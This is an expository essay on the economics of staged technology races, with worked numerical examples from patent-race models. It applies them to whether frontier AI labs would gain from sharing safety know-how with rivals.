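# Sharing Safety Know-How with Rivals in Staged Technology Races

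## Races in stages, and what safety know-how is

A staged race is a contest in which firms must complete several steps in a fixed order, and the first firm to finish the last step gets the largest reward. Economists began studying patents as staged races in the early 1980s. A firm must finish research before it can start development, and the second firm to finish may earn nothing. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also compete to be first, but their technology may be dangerous as well as valuable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize when a catastrophe at any one lab would wipe out every lab's stake.

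In a staged race, know-how is technical knowledge that lets a firm complete a stage sooner or more cheaply. A firm has an obvious commercial reason to keep its know-how from rivals. But some know-how makes a dangerous technology safer, and if a rival's accident could ruin the firm, it has a reason to want the rival to have that knowledge. Whether the firm gains by sharing depends a good deal on its position in the race.

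### One step or several

The patent-race models of about 1980 had a single step. A firm spends money on research, and its chance of a breakthrough at each moment depends only on its spending at that moment. A firm that has failed for ten years is no closer to a breakthrough than when it began. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls such races memoryless and points out that accumulated knowledge has no strategic value in them. No firm can pull ahead, so no firm has a lead to protect or give away.

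In a race with a second stage, a firm that has finished the first stage while its rival has not is the leader, and the rival is the laggard. The gap is the number of stages between them. The laggard may catch up, or it may decide that continuing is no longer worthwhile and leave the race for good, which economists call exit.

### The two-stage race, solved from the end

In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), Grossman and Shapiro added one intermediate step to the standard model. Two firms compete for a prize W, and each must complete two equally difficult stages, which can be thought of as research and development. Finishing the first stage earns nothing, but a firm must finish it before starting the second. Each firm always knows its rival's progress.

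While it stays in the race, a firm pays a running cost c per unit of time and completes its current stage at a rate a, so its average wait for a breakthrough is 1/a. It discounts future money at a rate r. V(i,j) is the value of the race to a firm that has finished i stages when its rival has finished j. A firm can be in one of four states: level at the start (0,0), ahead (1,0), behind (0,1), or level in the last stage (1,1).

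The value of a breakthrough in the first stage depends on what the firm can expect in the second, so the solution starts at the end and works backwards. Suppose both firms are in the last stage. A place in the race is like an asset whose yearly return must equal the income and the expected gains and losses that come with it:

rV(1,1) = −c + a[W − V(1,1)] − aV(1,1)

The firm pays c. At rate a it wins, and swaps its place in the race for the prize. At rate a its rival wins, and its place becomes worthless. Rearranging gives

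V(1,1) = (aW − c)/(r + 2a).

As a running example, suppose a = 0.5, r = 0.1, c = 5 and W = 100, and both firms keep the same effort throughout. If the unit of time is a year, each stage takes a firm two years on average. These values give V(1,1) = (50 − 5)/1.1 = 40.9.

With that number in hand, one can value the state in which one firm leads. The leader wins W if it makes the next breakthrough, and drops to V(1,1) if the laggard does. The laggard rises to V(1,1) if it makes the next breakthrough, and gets nothing if the leader does:

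V(1,0) = (aW + aV(1,1) − c)/(r + 2a) = (50 + 20.45 − 5)/1.1 = 59.5

V(0,1) = (aV(1,1) − c)/(r + 2a) = (20.45 − 5)/1.1 = 14.05

At the start, each firm has an equal chance of becoming the leader or the laggard:

V(0,0) = (aV(1,0) + aV(0,1) − c)/(r + 2a) = (29.75 + 7.02 − 5)/1.1 = 28.9

| State | Firm's position | Value of the race | Chance of winning | Gain from its next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
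| (0,0) | level at the start | 28.9 | 1/2 | 30.6 |
| (1,0) | leader | 59.5 | 3/4 | 40.5 |
| (0,1) | laggard | 14.05 | 1/4 | 26.9 |
| (1,1) | level in the last stage | 40.9 | 1/2 | 59.1 |

The first breakthrough roughly doubles the value of the race to the firm that makes it and halves its value to the other. The laggard still has a one in four chance of winning. Whether a paid deal can benefit both firms depends on their joint profit, the sum of their expected profits, which is 73.55 once one of them leads.

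The laggard stays in this race because catching up is worth more than it costs. A breakthrough costs c/a = 10 on average and lifts the laggard into a state worth 40.9. If the running cost rises to 16, a breakthrough costs 32 on average and leads to a state worth only 30.9. The laggard then quits, and the leader carries on alone in a race worth (aW − c)/(r + a) = 56.7 to it. The laggard begins to quit at a running cost of about 15.6. Both firms would still enter at a cost of 16, since the race is worth 11.2 to each at the start. Each knows, though, that it will leave if the other finishes the first stage first. Grossman and Shapiro point out the same possibility, and in their simulations exit was most likely when fixed costs were high, the prize was small, or the firms discounted the future heavily.

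### How hard each firm works

The running example holds effort fixed to keep the arithmetic short. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, each firm chooses its success rate, and each further increase in that rate costs more than the last. A firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain from it. It therefore works harder when the next breakthrough would bring a larger gain.

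The last column of the table is therefore a rough guide to effort, though the values would shift somewhat if the firms could adjust. It also matches Grossman and Shapiro's proof that the leader works harder than the laggard, and that both work hardest once the laggard has drawn level in the last stage. At that point the former leader has more to lose than before and the former laggard has more to win. Extra effort by one firm also makes its rival's current position less valuable, so the rival has more to gain from a breakthrough and works harder too. As a result, the two firms together spend more than would maximise their joint profit.

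Their theory does not determine whether the firms' efforts rise or fall from their starting levels. In most of the simulations in which the laggard stayed in the race, the leader sped up after its first breakthrough. The laggard never sped up in these simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro constructed an example in which it would.

Doraszelski disputes the general pattern. In the two-stage race, a firm's past effort helps it only by completing a stage, and unfinished work does not improve its chances. In his model, past effort keeps adding to the chance of discovery, so a firm with a large stock of knowledge can ease off, and the laggard eventually works harder than the leader. Competition is also not always fiercest when the firms are level. He cites the race to sequence the human genome, in which the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after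 the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998. The objection has some force for AI, because Gan assumes that better models speed up the research that produces their successors, and in that case work within a stage probably counts for something. Gan's scenario also departs from stages of equal difficulty. It runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

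Position in a race may affect caution as well as effort. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose each round between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The evidence for this is thin, because in regressions on 338 participants the effect of position was just significant when the analysis included each player's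 first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The opponent's choice in the previous round was a much better predictor.

### Leapfrogging

A laggard leapfrogs its rival when it jumps into the lead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) used three models to show that whether a laggard can leapfrog may determine whether there is a race at all.

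They start with a race without stages, in which a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience. Two firms gain experience at the same speed, but one began a moment earlier. The race would be profitable for one firm but would lose money for two. The late starter could still win by luck, but it can never become the favourite while the early starter keeps going. In equilibrium it drops out at once, however small the head start. This again follows from reasoning backwards. If both carried on, the early starter would be the first to reach the point at which staying is profitable even against a rival. From then on it would never leave, so the late starter would have to. The late starter foresees this and quits immediately to save its money. Fudenberg and colleagues call the result ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

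Splitting the work into two stages weakens the result. The firm with less experience may get lucky, finish the first stage before its rival, and become the favourite. That hope can keep it in the race for a while, or to the end.

Delays in information have a similar effect. They can keep a race going that would end if the leader knew its rival's latest moves. In the third model, each firm sees only what its rival had done by the previous period, and it can advance one step, or two steps at more than double the cost. A firm that is one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, because it may draw level before the leader can react. A firm that is two steps behind quits. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the firms compete only when they are level.

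The running example avoids ε-preemption for a simpler reason. Its laggard can draw level but cannot overtake without winning outright, and it stays in the race because two firms can both profit at a running cost of 5. In a less profitable race, a gift of know-how can change whether the laggard stays, because it changes the size of the gap.

### What makes know-how safety know-how

Safety know-how lowers the chance of an accident, or the cost of reaching a given level of safety. In Gan's formula, a stock S of safety knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), where the hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not already occurred. A year of safety research at his baseline adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. He fitted these figures to a scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism and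 are not estimates of real risk. Safety know-how might be worth passing on because, under this formula, it keeps reducing the danger from later, stronger systems.

In Gan's equations, safety knowledge has no effect on how fast a lab advances, so a lab could give all of it away without bringing the recipient any nearer to the finish. Separability is the degree to which safety know-how can pass to a rival without also raising the rival's capability, and in these equations it is perfect. Real techniques are often less separable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. It counts as a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better. Even a fully separable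 technique might improve safety less than expected because of risk compensation, in which a firm takes more risk once a safety measure has made each risky step less dangerous.

Grossman and Shapiro's firms have no reason to care about each other's safety, because a rival can affect them only by winning. Recent models of AI races add a shared loss, in which one firm's accident harms its rivals as well as itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes an extreme case, in which both firms face a disaster that would end their profits permanently when the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed and is the same for both firms, so neither has safety know-how of its own to share or withhold. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops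 can never start again, but it keeps earning from the technology it has already built, and new risk ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that quits a patent race loses far more, because it gives up any chance of the prize.

### Four things a firm can disclose

Disclosure means giving know-how or evidence to rivals, by publishing it or sharing it privately, whether or not the firm receives anything in return. Its effect on the race depends on what the firm gives.

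A leader can give its rival the results of a stage it has finished. In the two-stage race, a laggard one stage behind then joins the leader in the last stage without doing any further work. In AI, for example, a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced a neural network design called deep residual networks in 2015. Bucknall and colleagues credit the design with greatly advancing the frontier of deep learning, and labs that adopted it did not have to discover it themselves. Gan considers the limiting case, in which every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier and none can lead.

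A firm can also disclose a method that only lowers the cost of safety, leaving each firm at the stage it had reached. One AI example is *Inspect*, software from the UK AI Safety Institute for testing models, which an international network of such institutes used in a joint trial. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that general software for safety research could help capability research too, although they think the extra help may be small given how many tools already exist.

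The closest historical parallel is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides could see the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the same case to argue for sharing methods of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and adds that sharing them would also signal a wish to avoid a race. The comparison is encouraging only for techniques that resemble the early locks, which could not help anyone build a better bomb. Human feedback differs from the locks because it also improves the model.

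Evidence of a danger changes what rivals believe about the technology without giving them a new tool. An incident report, for example, describes how an AI system caused harm and under what conditions. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never became public. Some evidence is hard to release safely. For instance, tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon involve information that governments want to protect.

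Finally, a firm can disclose how far it has got without disclosing how it got there. A lab might announce that an unreleased model can now automate machine-learning engineering. Grossman and Shapiro assume that rivals see such progress at once, though they call delayed observation the realistic case. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, rivals cannot see a firm's internal capability until it deploys the system. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder for the two to hold back together. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which firms choose whether to announce a first-stage success. They reveal it only if it comes soon after the start, and after a certain time neither firm reveals anything.

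In practice, disclosing one thing often reveals another. When a developer announces progress, rivals learn that the problem is solvable, and perhaps easier than they feared, which may help them even if the method stays secret. A report that a model has dangerous skills also reveals that its developer can build such a model.

### How know-how travels, and how much arrives

Publication gives know-how to every rival at once, including those the discloser would rather not help. In a private exchange, the discloser picks the recipient, as the United States did with its nuclear locks. In licensing, a firm discloses know-how to a rival for payment. A joint body produces or holds know-how for its members. In Grossman and Shapiro's research joint venture, for example, the firms carry out the first stage together and compete in the second, and the US and British AI safety institutes have tested models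 jointly.

Whatever the channel, the recipient may be able to use only part of what it receives, and that part is the spillover. If the leader in the running example discloses its finished stage and the laggard can use all of it, the value of the laggard's position rises from 14.05 to 40.9. If the disclosure only doubles the laggard's speed in the first stage, from 0.5 to 1, the position is worth (40.9 − 5)/(0.1 + 0.5 + 1) = 22.4, and the gain is less than a third of what full spillover would bring. Gan expects real releases by AI labs to fall short of full spillover because they come with a delay and labs keep part of their research private.

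## Why a leader would keep its results secret

Much of what a laggard gains from a disclosure comes at the leader's expense. In the running example, a leader that hands over its finished first stage for free loses its one-stage lead, and the race becomes level. The value of its position falls from 59.5 to 40.9, a loss of 18.6. Its chance of winning drops from three in four to one in two, which cuts the present value of its expected prize money by 20.7. The race also ends sooner, which saves it 2.1 in running costs.

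The laggard gains 26.9, more than the leader loses, but a leader that asks for nothing in return gets none of that gain. Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a leader that keeps a result secret can still disclose it later.

Partial spillover makes the loss smaller. If the disclosure only doubles the laggard's speed in the first stage, the leader's position is worth (50 + 40.9 − 5)/(0.1 + 0.5 + 1) = 53.7, which is 5.8 less than the 59.5 it is worth at the laggard's usual speed. With the leader's effort fixed, the position is worth 75 if the laggard makes no progress, and its value approaches 40.9 as the time the laggard needs to finish the first stage approaches zero. Any know-how that makes the laggard faster therefore lowers the value of the leader's position.

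### Know-how that lowers only the laggard's costs

Safety know-how doesn't always make a firm faster. Suppose both firms must run safety tests throughout the race, and the leader has found a way to run them that saves money but no time. Let k be the laggard's running cost, while the leader's own cost c stays at 5. As long as the laggard stays in the race, the leader's position is still worth 59.5, because that value does not depend on k. So if the laggard would have stayed in the race anyway, and works at the same rate as before, the leader loses nothing by sharing the method.

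The laggard's cost matters to the leader only because it decides whether the laggard stays. The laggard quits once its position is worth nothing, which puts the threshold at

k* = a²W/(r + 3a) = 25/1.6 = 15.6

If the laggard's cost is above that level, the leader continues alone, and the race is worth (50 − 5)/(0.1 + 0.5) = 75 to it. The table shows what happens if the leader lowers the laggard's cost to 5 by sharing its results.

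| Laggard's cost without the gift | Laggard's choice without the gift | Leader's value without the gift | Leader's value with the gift | Laggard's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stays | 59.5 | 59.5 | 6.6 |
| 15 | stays | 59.5 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| 20 | quits | 75 | 59.5 | 14.05 |

In the last row, the leader loses 15.5 by making the gift, nearly as much as it would lose by giving away the whole first stage. It takes this loss only if the gift lowers the laggard's costs enough to keep it from quitting. A smaller saving, from 20 to 16, would change nothing because the laggard would still quit. A leader that does not know its rival's costs has to judge how likely the gift is to keep the rival in the race. If it puts the chance at one in ten, its expected loss is about 1.55.

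The threshold rises in proportion to the prize. With a prize of 200, the laggard would stay in the race at any cost up to 31. Fewer laggards would then be close to quitting, so a leader could share cost-saving know-how with less risk of keeping a laggard from quitting.

The case for secrecy in the last row also depends on a laggard that faces high safety costs either paying them or leaving the race. It might instead stay in and skip the tests. The leader would then still have a competitor, now a dangerous one, which is even worse if the competitor's accident would harm the leader too.

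### If the laggard also speeds up

A leader can share cost-only know-how without loss only if the laggard's pace stays the same. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms choose how hard to work, so lower costs may also speed up the race. Suppose they lead the laggard to raise its rate from 0.5 to 0.6, which shortens its average stage from 24 months to 20. If the leader's own rate stays at 0.5, its value in a level last stage falls to 45/1.2 = 37.5. Its value while ahead falls by 3.25, to (45 + 0.6 × 37.5)/1.2 = 56.25. The leader would lose the same amount by sharing a quicker safety test that saved the laggard four months in each stage.

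Shared know-how gives the laggard a reason to speed up if it makes each extra experiment cheaper, but not if it lowers a cost that is the same at any pace, such as a yearly safety audit. Lowering that kind of cost may even slow the laggard down. In the running example, cutting k from 15 to 5 lowers the laggard's gain from its next breakthrough from 31.0 to 26.9, because being behind costs less.

Disclosure could also slow a rival down. *Some like it free* offers this as a reason innovators sometimes give proprietary technology to competitors for free. The competitors wait and imitate instead of investing in their own innovations. This would help a leader in the two-stage race only if the laggard expected more gifts, because once it has the first-stage result, only the second-stage result is left to wait for.

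### A breakthrough the rival cannot see

In the running example, the laggard knows it is behind. A firm that has made a breakthrough in private has another reason to keep quiet, because its rival would also learn from the disclosure where it stands in the race. Kim and Poggi (2025) study this case in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. Two firms race to develop a product, and each divides its effort between developing it directly with existing technology and researching a better technology that would let it develop the product faster. Their example is COVID-19 vaccines, which some companies made with viral vectors, a method already in use, and others with the newer mRNA technology.

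A firm that discovers the better technology can either patent it or keep it secret and develop the product alone. A patent reveals the discovery but lets the firm sell its rival a licence. Suppose development takes five years on average with the old technology and one year with the new, and the research takes two and a half years. The prize is 100, each firm pays 5 a year, and, as in Kim and Poggi's model, the firms do not discount the future.

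If the discoverer patents and licenses the technology, both firms develop at the faster rate and each firm's position is worth (100 − 5)/2 = 47.5 before any fee. A rival that refused the licence would be left with the old technology and a position worth (0.2 × 100 − 5)/1.2 = 12.5. In Kim and Poggi's model, the patent holder makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it charges the full difference of 35 and ends up with 47.5 + 35 = 82.5.

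If the discoverer stays silent, the rival keeps searching for what the discoverer already has. Suppose the rival would patent the technology on finding it, but the law would let the discoverer keep using it. Silence is then worth (100 + 0.4 × 47.5 − 5)/1.4 = 81.4, and disclosure is worth 1.1 more. If the prize is 200 instead of 100, disclosure is worth 165.8 and silence 167.1, so the discoverer prefers to conceal.

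A larger prize favours concealment because the benefit of sharing does not grow with it. Licensing ends the race after six months on average instead of about ten, which saves the two firms 3.6 in running costs whatever the prize. But the rival also learns from the patent that it should stop its research. It can then fall back on the old technology and expect 12.5, instead of the 10 it would have expected without that information. The discoverer has to leave the rival that extra 2.5, and keeps 1.1 of the saving. With a prize of 200, the information is worth 4.9 to the rival, which is more than the whole saving. In this example, concealment becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds 145.

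Whether a leader keeps a result secret also depends on what happens if the rival makes the same discovery. A prior-use right lets a firm keep using a technology it developed independently, even after another firm has patented it. Without that right, a firm that had kept its discovery secret would have to buy a licence from the patent holder or return to the old technology.

| Prize | Prior-use right | Disclose and license | Conceal |
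|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 82.5 | 71.4 |
| 100 | certain | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| 200 | none | 165.8 | 147.6 |
| 200 | certain | 165.8 | 167.1 |

Kim and Poggi measure the strength of the right by the probability that a firm succeeds in claiming it. At the rates used here, if that probability is three in four or less, disclosure is better whatever the size of the prize. They prove that when both the prize and the probability are high enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses anything. Between these two cases, they expect firms to disclose some discoveries. They also report that Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) found that large final rewards lead to secrecy in a model where rivals can copy a disclosed discovery. Published AI research is probably closer to that setting than to one with enforceable patents.

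A leader can keep its results secret only if its rivals can't see its research progress. In Kim and Poggi's model, when each firm can see the other's progress, the first to discover the technology always applies for a patent.

The discloser's reward in this model is the licence fee. Without it, the firm would get 47.5 by disclosing and 81.4 by saying nothing. The rival pays as much as 35 because the technology brings it to the prize sooner. Safety know-how that is fully separable from capability would not do that, so the rival would pay at most what the method saves it. In the running example, a cut in running cost from 15 to 5 is worth 13.2 to the laggard. The discloser would also need a way to stop rivals from using the method without paying, which conflicts with wanting them to use it. But a safety method that reveals nothing about the leader's own technology gives the rival no reason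 to change its plans, so the leader has less to protect by hiding it.

### When the rival might be about to give up

A firm may also stay silent in the hope that its rival will give up. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that do not know whether the first stage can be solved. The longer they work without success, the more they doubt that a solution exists, and eventually they quit. A firm that finds the solution can announce it and collect a reward, which it has to split if its rival has found the solution too. The announcement also lets both firms start on the second stage, which carries its own reward.

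In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the first reward is 1 and the second is 0.2. A firm that announces an early solution gets the first reward and an even chance of the second, for an expected total of 1.1. A firm that stays silent gets 1.2 if the rival quits or loses the second stage without solving the first, and an average of 0.6 if the rival solves the first stage in time. Compared with announcing, silence therefore gains the firm 0.1 or loses it 0.5, so it is better only when the rival has less than a one in six chance of catching up.

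A firm that succeeds early in the race announces it, because its rival still has plenty of time. Close to the moment when the rival will quit, the firm stays silent, because the rival's chance of success is small and an announcement would keep it in the race. In Song and Zhao's model, a solvable first stage takes one unit of time on average. Firms disclose a success that comes before 0.103, conceal one that comes later, and quit at 0.294 if they have had none. This secrecy can also hurt society, because the two firms give up after 0.588 units of combined research, while a single firm with no rival would have continued for 0.693.

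Keeping a rival in the race poses the same danger that the leader faces at the exit threshold in the running example. Cheaper research also has a large effect. When Song and Zhao cut the running cost for both firms from 0.8 to 0.2, the firms do not quit until 1.537, and they disclose any success that comes before 1.346. In the published version, Song and Zhao (2021) extend the model to unequal firms and find that a cost advantage always brings an information advantage. A leader that lowers its rival's costs might therefore also lose some of its information advantage.

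How long firms stay silent depends on the first reward. If a₁ and a₂ are the success rates in the two stages (1 and 0.5 in the example) and p₁ and p₂ are the two rewards, the period of concealment lasts

ln[a₁(p₁ + p₂)/(a₁p₁ − a₂p₂)]/(a₁ + a₂)

or 0.19 with the original numbers. If the first reward were 0.2 instead of 1, it would last 0.92, provided the firms stayed in the race that long. With no first reward at all, a firm would never disclose, since an announcement would bring it only an even chance at the second stage and silence would always offer more than that.

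Song and Zhao interpret the first reward as the value of an intermediate product that the firm can patent, such as a new engine for a fighter jet. A safety method might earn something similar if customers would pay for it separately. If the developer can use the method only in its own systems, the first reward is close to zero, and a firm in this model would keep the method secret. However, the model exaggerates the danger of sharing such a method, because every disclosure in the model gives the rival a completed stage. A safety method that leaves the first stage unsolved could keep the rival from dropping out only by lowering its cost of continuing.

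### How long to wait

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, ask when a firm should disclose a result that is still improving. After its breakthrough a firm can go on refining the innovation, with diminishing returns, and no rival can see that it has one. The race ends when any firm patents. Let D(t) be what the patent is worth to the discloser t years after its breakthrough, and L what a losing firm receives. With N rivals, each making breakthroughs at rate a, the firm waits until

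rD = −c + D′ − Na(D − L)

where D′ is the rate at which the patent is gaining value. The left side is the return the firm gives up each year by not patenting now. On the right are the running cost of another year, the improvement that year would bring, and the expected loss from a rival patenting first.

Competition shortens the wait before patenting. Suppose the patent's value rises towards 100 as D(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t)), losers get nothing, and a, r and c are as in the running example. A firm with no rivals waits 2.0 years and gets a patent worth 86. With one rival, it waits 0.9 years for a patent worth 59, and with three rivals, it waits less than six months for one worth 37.

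Hopenhayn and Squintani call this the fear of pre-emption. They cite Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that others were working on a telephone and filed his patent application before he had finished the invention. They also cite a survey of 1,478 American industrial research labs, which found that firms were slower to disclose when they were not in a patent race. They fitted an extended version of the model to the US seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s and estimated that the best length of research for society was 43% longer than the length firms chose. This estimate is weaker evidence than the survey because it comes from a calibration, in which they chose the parameters for the growth of an innovation's value to match observed research times and returns.

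Stronger patent rights can delay disclosure, because they also raise the value of a more polished innovation. In the example with one rival, doubling the patent's value from 50(1 − e^(−t)) to 100(1 − e^(−t)) lengthens the wait from 0.83 years to 0.90. More disclosure is also not always better for society. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that each hold private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. They find that rules that push all firms to disclose more may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

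In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a firm that discloses is rewarded with the value of the patent, which can include licence fees from firms that later build on it. The firm hurries because D, the first discloser's payoff, is larger than L, the payoff to the other firms. If a safety method earns its first discloser no more than it earns everyone else, D equals L, and the firm has no reason to publish before a rival does.

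Scientific credit may partly fill the gap, because it goes mainly to whoever publishes first. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill, used structural biology records to identify races between scientists to make the same discovery, and found that the winners received more attention than the losers. Such credit could give a lab's safety researchers a reason to publish quickly. But the lab decides whether they may, and it benefits only indirectly, perhaps by finding it easier to hire. This benefit could be enough to justify sharing a method that lowers a rival's safety costs, since sharing it may not hurt the leader, but it is unlikely to make up for the loss of a whole stage.

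## Why a leader might publish to make a rival quit

In most of the cases so far, disclosure helps a rival or keeps it in the race. But news of a leader's progress can also persuade a rival to quit, and the leader may gain a good deal if it does. Suppose both firms in the running example pay 20 a year instead of 5, and the laggard cannot see the leader's progress. While the laggard believes the two are level, it stays, because a level start is worth 4.5 to it. The leader's position is then worth 39.7. If the leader could prove that it had finished the first stage, the laggard would quit, raising the value of the leader's position to 50.

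However, proof usually reveals some know-how to the laggard. The laggard still quits if this raises its first-stage speed from 0.5 to 0.7, but if its speed rises to 1, it stays and the leader's position is worth only 35.8. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, works out when a leader should take this risk.

### Who moves when, and what the laggard sees

In Gill's model, two firms first do research and then decide whether to pay for development. Research gives each firm an intermediate result, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how promising its project looks. All values are equally likely, and the two firms' results are independent.

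The leader gets its result, x, first. It then simultaneously decides whether to pay a one-off development cost F or abandon the project for good, and whether to publish x, at a very small cost, or stay silent. It cannot exaggerate, because a publication has to contain enough detail for the rival to verify it.

The laggard sees whether the leader has published, but not whether it has paid for development. Then the laggard gets its own result, y. If the leader has published a better one, the laggard can use part of it, and its result rises to

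y + s(x − y)

where s is the spillover, between 0 and 1. If the laggard's own result is better, the publication does not help it. Finally, the laggard decides whether to pay F.

A firm that pays for development always gets an innovation, and a better intermediate result makes that innovation more likely to be valuable. An innovation developed from a result of x is worth (1 + x)/2 on average. The firm keeps all of that value if its rival has quit, but only a share m if both firms innovate. When competition in the final market is fierce, m is low. Unlike in the running example, the firms do not race for a single prize, but each would prefer to be the only one with an innovation to sell.

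A laggard that is sure the leader is investing continues only if m(1 + y)/2 is at least F, so its result y must be at least 2F/m − 1. If it is sure the leader has quit, y only needs to be at least 2F − 1. If it is unsure, its threshold lies between these two values.

When the leader publishes, the laggard applies the higher threshold. A leader that had abandoned the project would gain nothing from scaring off its rival, so it would not publish if doing so had even a small downside. The laggard therefore concludes that a leader that publishes is investing. Silence is harder to interpret, because the leader may have given up or may be hiding a very good result.

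### Why a very good result stays secret

Suppose development costs 0.6, each firm keeps 80% of its innovation's value when both innovate, and the spillover is one half. A laggard then needs a result of at least 0.5 to justify investing if it is sure the leader is investing, but only 0.2 if it is sure the leader has quit.

If the leader publishes a result of 0.4, a laggard at 0.3 rises to 0.35 and quits. If the leader instead publishes 0.9, the same laggard rises to 0.6 and stays in the race, because the better result contains more that the laggard can use.

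Whether publication changes the laggard's decision also depends on what the laggard would have done without it. With these numbers, the leader abandons results below 1/3, publishes those between 1/3 and 2/3, and pursues better ones in secret. The ranges in which the leader doesn't publish are equally wide, so a laggard that sees no publication thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the leader has quit. This puts the laggard's threshold for staying at 1/3. The laggard at 0.3 would therefore have quit even if the leader had not published its result of 0.4. The same publication would make a laggard at 0.4 quit when it would otherwise have stayed.

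The table shows the choice the leader makes before it knows the laggard's result. Profits exclude the cost of research already done.

| Leader's result | Chance that the laggard stays if the leader publishes | Chance that it stays if the leader is silent | Leader's profit from publishing and investing | Leader's profit from investing silently | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 67% | −0.015 | −0.037 | abandon |
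| 0.4 | 50% | 67% | 0.030 | 0.007 | publish |
| 0.6 | 60% | 67% | 0.104 | 0.093 | publish |
| 0.9 | 90% | 67% | 0.179 | 0.223 | stay silent |

Being able to publish also makes some weak projects profitable. A leader with a result of 0.35 would lose money if it invested without publishing, but makes a small profit if it does both.

The leader publishes more when spillovers are smaller. If the spillover is a quarter, publishing a result of 0.9 raises a laggard at 0.3 only to 0.45, so the laggard quits. The leader then publishes every result it pursues, and a leader that publishes nothing has given up. If the spillover is nine tenths, the leader publishes only results between about 0.33 and 0.52.

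Two more models find that firms keep their best work secret. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) finds that firms protect large inventions mainly by secrecy when property rights are weak. *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2026) studies two firms that already sell competing products and may share their production technologies. The incentive to share is strongest for technologies of middling efficiency, and at most one firm shares. An earlier version (Jansen, 2023) explains that as a technology improves, sharing it impresses the rival more at a steady rate, while the risk of losing it to imitation grows at an increasing rate.

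### How cost and competition change the answer

A leader publishes to deter only when publishing would make the laggard quit a race it would otherwise stay in. Gill finds four cases, which depend on the development cost F and the share m that each firm keeps.

| Development cost | Competition | What the leader does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| low: at most m/2 | weak or strong | always invests, never publishes | always invests |
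| middling: between m/2 and m | weak: m above 1/2 | abandons poor results, publishes middling ones, and hides very good ones unless spillovers are low | invests if its result is good enough, and needs a better one after a publication |
| middling: above m/2, at most 1/2 | strong: m at most 1/2 | always invests, never publishes | invests only with a result of at least 2F/m − 1 |
| high: above 1/2 and at least m | weak or strong | invests and publishes if its result is above 2F − 1 | always quits after a publication |

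When development is cheap, even the worst result is worth pursuing against an active rival. Publishing therefore cannot make a trailing rival quit, so the leader keeps its results to itself.

Strong competition with middling costs also leads to secrecy, for a different reason. A laggard that expects to face the leader is so cautious that the leader finds it worthwhile to invest whatever its result. Knowing this, the laggard assumes that a silent leader is investing. With a development cost of 0.3 and a kept share of 40%, the laggard quits if its own result is below 0.5, even though the leader has published nothing, so publishing could only help the laggard. The leader always publishes in some other equilibria, but Gill finds them unconvincing because they require the laggard to hold arbitrary beliefs about what silence would mean.

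When costs are high, the leader can publish safely however large the spillover. If development costs 0.6 and each firm keeps half its value, even a perfect innovation would earn the laggard only 0.5 against an active leader. The laggard therefore quits once it knows the leader is investing, so the leader can pursue any result above 0.2. In the earlier example, where competition was weaker, the leader gave up on any result below 1/3. Stronger competition therefore tends to make the leader invest more often in Gill's model. When m is at most one half, there is also a second equilibrium at high costs, in which the leader never publishes and its silence is enough to make the laggard quit.

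### Making the prize smaller, or the gap clearer

In Gill's model, the laggard quits because it learns that the leader is committed. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, give two other reasons why publication might drive a laggard out of a patent race. Publication can reduce the value of the patent, because a patent office compares each application with what is already public. It can also show the laggard how far behind it is.

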